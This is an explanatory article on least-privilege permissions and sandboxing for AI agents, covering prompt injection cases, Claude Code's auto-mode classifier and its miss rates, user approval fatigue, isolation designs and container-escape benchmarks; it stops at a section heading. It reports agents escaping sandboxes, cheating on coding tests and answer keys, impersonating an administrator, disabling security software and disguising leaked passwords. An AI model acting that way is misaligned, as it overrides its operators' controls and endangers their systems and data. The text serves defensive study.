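# Least-privilege permissions and sandboxing for AI agents

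## What is an AI agent's privilege, and who might abuse it?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools that let it act on files, programs, networks or accounts. It can search a mailbox, run a program it has just written or change a record in a company database, and it chooses the steps itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent's privilege is everything it can do through the tools, accounts and machines within its reach, whether or not anyone expects it to. Two ideas for limiting privilege are decades older than language models. Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task requires. A sandbox is an environment that limits what code running inside it can read, change or contact.

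Permissions and sandboxes matter more now because companies give agents a great deal of access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering article from the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, a level of access the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. The article splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but each new permission increases the possible damage. Permissions and sandboxes are ways to limit what engineers call the blast radius, the most damage a failed agent could do with the access it has.

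### One turn of the loop

A user might ask an office assistant, an agent that reads their mail and files, to find recent messages about a conference, summarize what the organizers decided and save the summary as a file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar request to show how an ordinary sentence turns into a series of actions on a computer.

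The model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. The harness is the ordinary software that keeps the loop going and carries out the model's tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the office assistant would work the same way. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a mail search. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may then request to open two of the messages and, after that, to write a file. The turn ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool request. It may have made hundreds of tool calls by then.

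A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it, so this is the point where a permission can take effect. The harness can run the call, refuse it, or ask the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write rules for each of these outcomes. The program checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", so a narrow "allow" rule cannot override a broad "deny" rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, not the model. Telling Claude in a prompt to leave a folder alone therefore affects what Claude tries to do, but doesn't change what Claude Code allows.

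Checks in the harness have gaps, though. A rule against a particular command matches the command's text, and a different wording will often start the same program. For a limit that does not depend on wording, the documentation recommends the sandbox, which constrains the code while it runs. However, Codex's sandbox applies only to the tool that Codex itself supplies for running commands, and Bolin notes that tools from other providers have to enforce their own guardrails. An agent's real privilege therefore includes every route by which it can act, even those the harness does not check.

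### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One was that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also pointed out that if few programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses it.

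Two of the other principles belong with this one. The first is to refuse by default: a system should list what it permits, in what is now called an allowlist, and refuse everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder defended this principle by considering what happens when the designer makes a mistake. If the person setting up the office assistant forgets to permit a folder it needs, the assistant fails and the user complains the same day. If that person instead lists forbidden folders and forgets the one with the salary records, everything seems to work, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the records leak. The second principle is to check every access to every object, which for an agent means checking the two-hundredth tool call as carefully as the first. It also calls for suspicion of any shortcut that relies on remembering the result of an earlier check.

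Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings of possible trouble, not as absolute rules. Agents make the principles harder to apply in a new way. A phone app's developer can list the permissions the app needs once, and outsiders can inspect the code to see whether the list is reasonable. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed code of this kind to inspect. The user gives the agent its task in a written request, and the least access it needs changes with each request.

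Established security principles still describe agent failures fairly well. Christodorescu and colleagues identified which principles were violated in eleven real attacks on agent products. The agent had more privilege than it needed in six of the attacks, and in all eleven, information moved between trusted and untrusted places in a way the system should have prevented.

### The confused deputy

Some problems arise because a program can use one party's privilege while acting on another's request. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission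 to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

The compiler had the right to write to the billing file, and it used that right on behalf of a customer who did not. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from each and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but decided against it, because some people had good reason to write in that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. Hardy instead favored capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and grant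 the right to write to it. A customer could then give the compiler only authority that the customer already had.

An agent that reads untrusted text is in the compiler's position. Its authority comes from its user, but the text it reads may come from anyone who can send an email or edit a web page. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the agent's position is harder to fix. He compares agents with databases, which attackers used to trick by typing commands into forms meant for names or addresses. Developers solved that problem by passing the command and the typed-in value separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that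 process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to read. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks the problem may never be completely fixed. The advice for designers is to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the agent can also use its tools.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in the material it reads, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, so developers can't simply train models to ignore all such instructions. An agent learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation. An agent summarizing a software bug report may find that the report depends on a second one, and do well to summarize both. These cases differ from a hijacking in who wrote the text and how far it pulls the agent from its task, but an agent often has no reliable way to establish who wrote the text.

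### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides it into two types. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. In a direct injection, the malicious text enters through the agent's input, where the user types.

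An attacker can abuse an agent's privileges by tricking its user into entering a malicious prompt. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic posed as a colleague and sent an employee an ordinary-looking request with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of them. Anthropic's defenses inside the model look for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have held: a block on the outgoing connection, and a boundary that kept the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

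Models resist most injections of the more familiar type. The same article reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker, the success rate was 5 to 6%. The second rate is probably more relevant to an office assistant with a determined enemy, because strangers can keep sending messages to its mailbox.

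### Three sources of harm

External attackers are one of three sources of harm in Anthropic's scheme. They work through the tools, files and networks that an agent touches. They can hijack the agent, making it carry out their instructions, or they can break into the ordinary software around the model, as they would with any other program.

User misuse is directing the agent to do something harmful, on purpose or through carelessness. Anthropic's examples include users who intend harm, users who run a destructive command without understanding it, and users who tell the agent to get around a check they have come to find annoying. The boundary between user misuse and external attack is blurry. The phished employee, for example, entered a prompt that the attacker wrote.

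Model misbehavior is harm caused by a misaligned agent, here meaning one that pursues something its developer and user did not intend, with no attacker involved. Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark it was taking to decrypt the answer key. The company does not expect this problem to shrink automatically as models improve. Weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger models make fewer errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, particularly those nobody thought to write down.

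### One bad instruction, with broad and with narrow access

Four kinds of access largely determine what the office assistant could do in any of these cases. Network access covers where it can send data and what it can fetch. Traffic leaving an environment is called egress. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system that their holder may act. Compute is the machines and running time available to the agent. Write access covers what the agent can create, alter or delete.

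Suppose a stranger emails the user a message containing a hidden instruction to gather confidential messages and send them to an outside address. When the user asks for the conference summary, the assistant reads the stranger's message along with the others, and the model tries to follow the hidden instruction. The table compares two ways of setting up the same assistant.

| | Broad access, and what the instruction could do with it | Narrow access, and what is left |
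|---|---|---|
| Network | Any website and any email address: the mailbox goes to the stranger | The company's mail and file servers only, with no outgoing mail: the messages have nowhere to go |
| Credentials | The user's own login: the attack spreads to every service the user can open | A short-lived token for one mail folder: only the conference messages are open to the assistant |
| Compute | Any program, for any length of time: the stranger's software runs at the company's expense | No running of programs, and a time limit on the task |
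| Writing | Any message or file: the originals disappear, or a contract changes | One new file: the summary may be false |

The model is equally easy to trick in both columns. With narrow access, the worst result is probably a misleading summary, which could still do harm if the user relied on it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar email attack that requires an agent to read strangers' mail, have access to private messages and be able to send data out. Restricting any one of these abilities makes it much harder to steal the messages.

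Narrow access is less convenient. The assistant in the right-hand column cannot send the finished summary to the rest of the team, so the user must send it or grant another permission. A common compromise is to allow low-risk actions automatically and ask the user before taking others. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out.

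*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organizations to also consider solutions other than agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. TechInformed reported that the agencies warned against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and recommended starting with low-risk tasks.

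This kind of attack has already worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker sent the victim a message containing a hidden prompt. When the victim asked Copilot about the message, for example to summarize it, Copilot searched for sensitive information and hid it in a harmless-looking link in its reply. When the victim clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. A ban on outgoing email would not have stopped the attack, because Copilot did not need to send any. Network limits have to cover every path by which data can leave, including links in the assistant's replies.

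## Why would the same limits work against hijackers, malicious users and misaligned agents?

The office assistant with narrow access was as easy for a stranger to trick as the one with broad access, but it could do much less harm afterward. The same restrictions would also limit the harm done by a malicious user, or by an assistant that set out to do something nobody had asked for.

### Chance of failure and possible damage

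Expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong on each task, and the worst it could do with its access would cost $1 million. The expected harm is then at most $1,000 per task. Training that halves the chance of failure lowers that maximum to $500. Cutting the agent's access so that the worst outcome costs $10,000 lowers it to $10, with no change to the model.

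The chance of failure has several parts, because an outsider may hijack the agent, a user may misuse it, or the model may misbehave on its own. Written out, the bound looks like this:

expected harm ≤ (chance of hijacking + chance of misuse + chance of misbehavior) × worst possible damage

Training a model to resist prompt injection lowers the chance of hijacking but leaves the chances of a malicious user or a misaligned agent about the same. Reducing the worst damage an agent can do lowers the expected harm from all three. The person setting the permissions therefore doesn't need to know which of the three is most likely. This helps because nobody has a good estimate of how often next year's models will misbehave.

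Anthropic applies this reasoning to credentials. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside the sandbox can leak it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds a creative way to reach its goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may take more initiative than the user would approve, misjudge what an action will affect, follow an injected instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. The defense in all four cases is to block the action. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is mainly about attacks, but it notes that the same layers of defense may help when an agent causes harm with no attacker involved.

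Permissions also fail in a different way from training. The Forum calls defenses such as classifiers, which are models trained to sort safe inputs or actions from dangerous ones, probabilistic, meaning that they make attacks succeed less often. A rule that blocks a network connection is deterministic, so it produces the same result for the same request every time, however persuasive the text that led the agent to make the request. A deterministic rule can still be unreliable if it is badly written or has a bug. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that no current security measure for agents offers a formal guarantee, and that developers should therefore combine several layers of defense, including least privilege.

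### Why checks on intent missed the phishing prompt

An Anthropic employee pasted in a phishing prompt, and Claude sent out the cloud credentials. The defenses that failed depend on knowing what the user wants.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the results of earlier tool calls, where injected instructions usually appear. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to a stranger, the reviewer blocks the transfer because the user never requested it, even though the reviewer hasn't read the page.

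This method assumes that the user's messages express what the user wants. In the phishing exercise they expressed what the attacker wanted, so the theft matched the request. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. A malicious user's messages do express what the user wants, so a harmful action would again match the request. Blocking the outgoing connection would stop the transfer in both cases, regardless of who wanted it or why.

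The aftermath showed how easily one kind of attack can turn into another. When the team shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. A prompt written to fool a person into pasting it could now reach agents as an indirect injection. The team added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

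Anthropic has since made some of auto mode's rules work more like permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To take such an action, the user must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This would probably have helped in the phishing exercise. But the classifier must still recognize that an action would send code or secrets outside, and an attacker who can persuade someone to paste in a prompt might also persuade them to change a setting.

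### How often model-level defenses fail

Models have become better at resisting injection since Anthropic published its figures for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. A new benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks has replaced the one behind those figures, on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. TechFeed reported in August that single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the new benchmark, and that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

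A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when attempts take little effort, because an attacker can choose to make many. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time in 15 attempts and about 86% of the time in 1,000. The measured rate for 15 attempts was 2.0%, probably lower than 3% because attempts against the same well-defended scenario tend to fail together.

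An attacker can also study the target. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with that product's own automatic review. Most of Claude's resistance seems to have come from the models themselves, because the average success rate was only 0.09% with auto mode switched off. However, Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older Claude model, not the models it was testing. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger designed specifically for auto mode. It succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample, without ever telling the model to do anything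 harmful. The 720 failed attempts are therefore good evidence about the attacks that Trajectory Labs tried, but little evidence about new ones.

The results also vary widely when the danger comes from the agent's own initiative. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code routine maintenance tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request did not specify exactly what to change or how much. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the detailed counts. The table compares the result with Anthropic's own tests.

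| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorized actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 142 | 81% |

Part of the gap arises because some of the unauthorized changes never reached the reviewing model. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without review, on the grounds that developers can inspect and undo such edits later. But the model still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions that did reach it. The evaluation consisted entirely of ambiguous requests, so the miss rate is probably lower in ordinary work, although people often give ambiguous instructions there too.

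Anthropic found a similar weakness when it examined its classifier's misses. In most of them, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Outside testing has helped in other areas. After the safety company Apollo Research shared some successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still describes auto mode as a layer to use inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one".

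### Asking the user to approve each action

The older alternative is to have the user approve each action. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of requests, and by August the figure was 97%. Users might approve this many because nearly all the requests are safe, so the high rate does not by itself show that they have stopped reading them.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Their attention also declined with repetition, with the refusal rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that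 the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so using both together would have added very little to auto mode alone.

The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own data at risk, so a developer connected to a live database might be more careful. Evidence from real sessions is consistent with the experiment, though weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

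People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. This suggests that agents should ask less often, which access limits make possible. When Anthropic introduced a sandbox that let Claude Code write freely inside the user's workspace but denied it network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. The Frontier Model Forum says that approvals people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

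Even if users were more attentive, approval would still offer no protection against a malicious user, because the user decides what to approve.

### Agents that nobody attacked

Much of the evidence for restricting agents comes from attacks. But *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 report from the security company Irregular, tests whether agents push against access limits when nobody has told them to. Irregular built a network for a fictional company, with real servers and applications, and gave ordinary office tasks to agents built on publicly available models.

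In the clearest case, a user asked a research system for a fact that appeared only in a restricted document on the company's internal wiki. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which had an ordinary user's login and internet access and could run any code it wrote. The wiki denied access to the document, and the analyst reported this. The lead agent's instructions told it not to accept refusals and to have its analysts work around obstacles creatively, so it pressed the analyst to try again, with growing urgency. The analyst then looked up the wiki's source code, found a flaw, used it to pose as an administrator and returned the restricted information to the user. Neither agent's instructions had mentioned security, and nobody had injected a prompt.

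Irregular's other two scenarios begin with a malicious request, so they are evidence about misuse as well as misbehavior. In one, an intruder on the company's chat asked a backup agent to download a file that contained malware. The server's security software blocked the download. In one run, the agent tried to switch the software off but failed because its account had few privileges. It then searched its own tool folder, found a file containing an administrator's password, and used that password to disable the protection. In the other scenario, a user asked two agents to publish a post containing login details. The agents refused in most runs, but in some they disguised the password to get it past the company's filter for leaked secrets.

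Irregular reports that these things happened in "some runs" but gives no rates, so the experiment shows that such behavior is possible but not how common it is. The instructions were also unusually insistent, although developers do write similar phrases to make agents more persistent. Irregular also cites a case outside the experiment, from February 2026, in which a coding agent trying to stop a web server met an authentication barrier and found another way to gain full control of the machine. Anthropic describes a milder case from its own staff's work. A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account, and auto mode blocked the action.

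Irregular concludes that conventional controls fell short even though its fictional company had followed good practice, including least privilege. But the company seems to have given its agents more access than they needed. An agent that summarizes wiki pages does not need to run arbitrary code or browse the whole internet, and a backup agent should not be able to read an administrator's password. In the backup scenario, the low-privilege account worked as intended until the agent found a credential that should not have been there. The wiki scenario supports Irregular's conclusion better because the flaw was in the wiki's own access checks, but the analyst would have had a harder time finding it without internet access.

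### Where the cases differ

The inequality uses a single figure for the worst possible damage, whatever the cause. This is a fair approximation when an outsider hijacks an agent through an email, since the outsider can act only through the agent's access. It is less accurate when the person or model behind the harm has other ways to act.

A malicious user may hold the relevant permissions legitimately. A payroll clerk who wants to leak salaries can open the salary file without an agent, so denying the agent access to it would mostly inconvenience the clerk. Limits on the agent still stop users from using privileges that the agent has and they lack, as Tymshare's customer did with the compiler, and they reduce how much a user can do quickly and at scale. They don't prevent the harm that a user's own access allows, which has to be limited by managing employees' permissions. Zhang and colleagues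 set the problem of malicious users aside by assuming that both the user's requests and the user's own agent are benign.

Often the user also controls the settings. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Most of these people presumably wanted to work faster, but a malicious user can change the same settings. Limits bind such a user only if someone else sets them, such as an employer's administrator. Otherwise, much depends on whether the model refuses, and newer models do not always refuse more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared.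 It resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5, so progress against hijackers does not guarantee progress against malicious users.

Someone who runs their own copy of a model sets the agent's limits themselves, because they write the harness, supply the credentials and decide what the agent can contact. The Frontier Model Forum treats criminals' use of agents for cyberattacks as a separate problem from securing the agents that companies deploy for ordinary purposes. Least privilege can still reduce the damage, but the target has to apply it, by limiting what an intruder can reach after breaking into one account.

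Limiting a model's permissions doesn't stop it from giving dangerous advice. A chatbot with no tools can write the same instructions for making a weapon as an agent with many. A sandbox keeps the model's code away from other machines, but the user can still read the instructions. To prevent this kind of harm, developers have to rely on refusals and on filters for what the model writes. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to other models.

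A capable misaligned agent may attack the sandbox itself, as may a hijacked agent whose attacker orders it to break out. The worst possible damage then depends on what lies outside the sandbox as well as on what the permissions allow. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that advanced models could reliably escape sandboxes with common configuration mistakes when prompted to do so. Models sometimes try to escape without being told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases where something outside would help with the task. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%. Training and instructions therefore affect both the chance of failure and whether the limit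 on damage holds.

Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards when it assumes worse misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes sandboxing among several measures against misaligned models. Anthropic considers these measures "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if hidden misalignment affects a model's behavior everywhere. It also considers a severe form of this last problem very unlikely to exist in its models, so it relies more on that low probability where its limits on damage are weakest.

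## How is an agent's code isolated from the computer it runs on, and how reliably?

A coding agent spends much of its time running programs, many of which it has just written, on a computer such as the user's laptop or a server that the agent's provider operates. Without isolation, each program can do whatever the account that started it can do, such as read saved passwords or delete files. Isolation puts a boundary between the program and the rest of the machine, known as the host. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the boundary surrounds the code that the agent runs, not the model.

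NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends setting limits in the operating system because they then cover every program inside the sandbox. Checks in the harness miss any programs that a command starts.

### What the code shares with the host

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware, memory and files. To open a file or connect to a network, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. The main kinds of isolation differ in which kernel receives those requests.

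The lightest kind of isolation is a set of rules that the host's kernel applies to one process (a running program) and everything it starts. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux work this way. The rules might let a program read most files and write in one folder, but block all network connections.

A container gives code its own view of a computer, with separate files, network settings and list of running programs. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that containers are generally not a strong boundary by themselves. The centre recommends, as a bare minimum, running the container inside a virtual machine.

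gVisor is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program between a container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. NVIDIA prefers it to a plain container but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of a virtual machine.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the real processor and memory among the virtual machines, and other software imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Code that takes over a virtual machine's kernel does not yet control the real computer.

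| | Shared with the host | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on one process (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The kernel, and any files the rules permit | A flaw in the kernel, a gap in the rules, or an outside program that acts for the code |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel, and any folders or services the administrator connects | A flaw in the kernel or the container software, or a configuration mistake |
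| Container with a substitute kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, but only through a limited set of requests | Usually one flaw in gVisor and another beneath it, or a configuration mistake |
| Virtual machine | The processor, the memory, the software that imitates devices, and any shared folders | A flaw in the hypervisor or an imitated device, or a mistake in what the machine shares |

The table ranks the kinds of isolation from weakest to strongest, assuming each is set up carefully. A container with administrator access to the host protects less than strict rules on a single process, and a virtual machine that shares the user's entire home folder protects very little.

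Large cloud providers typically use gVisor or very small virtual machines such as Firecracker, which emulates few devices, leaving less to attack. Marchand and colleagues note that much open-source agent software and many tools on developers' own machines still use ordinary containers because they are fast and compatible with other software.

### Anthropic's three designs

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how much to trust the products. Willison praises Anthropic's May 2026 article as an exception. It describes three products, each with a different kind of isolation, chosen largely based on what the product's users can judge for themselves.

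Claude.ai, the chat service, can write and run code to analyze data or generate a file. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for the session. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so the main danger is to Anthropic's systems and to other customers. These limits make the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and no direct access to the user's files.

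Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine because it needs the developer's files and tools. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. A sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap later cut these permission prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. Anthropic published the sandbox's source code so that outsiders can check its isolation.

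The weak point of this design is a privileged program outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that program to run a command without protection. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers also reported three flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code was reading the project's settings, which could contain commands, during startup. It now processes those settings only after the user agrees.

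Claude Cowork does general office work, and its users often can't tell a harmless command from a destructive one, so Anthropic gave it a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment. The first version ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer and could access only a folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's main credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control inside it.

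At first, Anthropic ran the whole agent loop inside Cowork's virtual machine. No program outside had the authority to grant an exception, so neither a hijacked agent nor a careless user could request one. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and kept only code execution inside, so Claude can now help the user diagnose a failed start. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections the agent's code can use. That seems right for the code, but a flaw in the loop's own software would now be on the host, outside the virtual machine.

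Anthropic also moved Cowork's local add-ons, which connect it to tools such as databases, out of the virtual machine. Some of them need to work with other programs on the host, and running them inside the virtual machine made them harder to audit. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. The virtual machine therefore doesn't contain the damage a malicious or badly written add-on could do.

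### Limits on files and computing power

Cowork offers three levels of access to a shared folder. With read-only access, the agent can summarize a folder of contracts but can't change them. Read-write access lets it create, edit and delete files. An intermediate level allows writing but not deletion, which suits a folder where the agent files new invoices next to old ones. The folder still needs a backup, because an agent that can edit a file can presumably overwrite its contents.

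Folder limits also depend on the software checking where a link leads before allowing access, because a link inside a shared folder may point to a file outside it. Company administrators can restrict which folders employees may share.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block an agent from writing outside the project folder, because computers run some files automatically, such as the settings that load when a user opens a command window. An agent that could change one of these files could make its code run later, outside the sandbox. NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the project folder, but Claude Code's sandbox allows them by default. Reading a stored password is less dangerous when the agent has no network connection to send it over, but blocking reads still helps if the network block fails.

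A sandbox can also limit how much computing power an agent's code uses. On Linux, a feature called control groups can cap a container's processor time, memory and number of processes, and an administrator can give a virtual machine a fixed share of the host's processors and memory. If a faulty test keeps starting copies of itself, a cap on processes stops it before the computer freezes. The same caps limit how much computing a hijacker can do at the victim's expense.

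These caps do little to stop an agent from working out how to escape, because the model does its reasoning on another computer. Limits on running time and token use are more relevant. Marchand and colleagues found that the rate at which models escaped from containers rose roughly with the logarithm of their token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A tighter budget reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and it also restricts legitimate work, since useful tasks can take many hours.

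NVIDIA also recommends destroying and rebuilding sandboxes regularly, after each task or, for virtual machines, perhaps once a week. Otherwise they accumulate passwords, code and tools from earlier jobs, which anyone who later hijacked the agent could access.

### Escapes from containers

The most systematic evidence on containers comes from SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark built by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced it in March 2026 as the first of its kind. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent inside a container must read a file outside it. The researchers plant a known weakness in every container, either a configuration mistake or software with a published flaw. The agent is told to escape but not which weakness is present, and nobody tries to stop it. The container runs inside a virtual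 machine, so an agent that gets out is still in a sandbox.

In the first round, Marchand and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Both leading models did well on tasks that a security professional could finish in under half an hour. They succeeded 40% of the time on medium-difficulty tasks and never on the hardest ones. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, but it stopped trying in 92% of its failures and often objected to the task partway through, so its score may understate its skill.

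The results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It had 40 times as many tokens per attempt as the earlier models, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. In all 14 failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model crashed it while attacking. In real use, a crash would end the attempt and probably alert somebody.

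Each task includes a weakness that the researchers knew an attacker could exploit, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can escape from any container. It does show that an ordinary configuration mistake or a missed update can be enough to let a strong model out. Even the specialists who built the test accidentally left four other escape routes, including default login details in the surrounding virtual machine, which models found during development. A busy software team would probably leave more. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

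### Escapes from virtual machines

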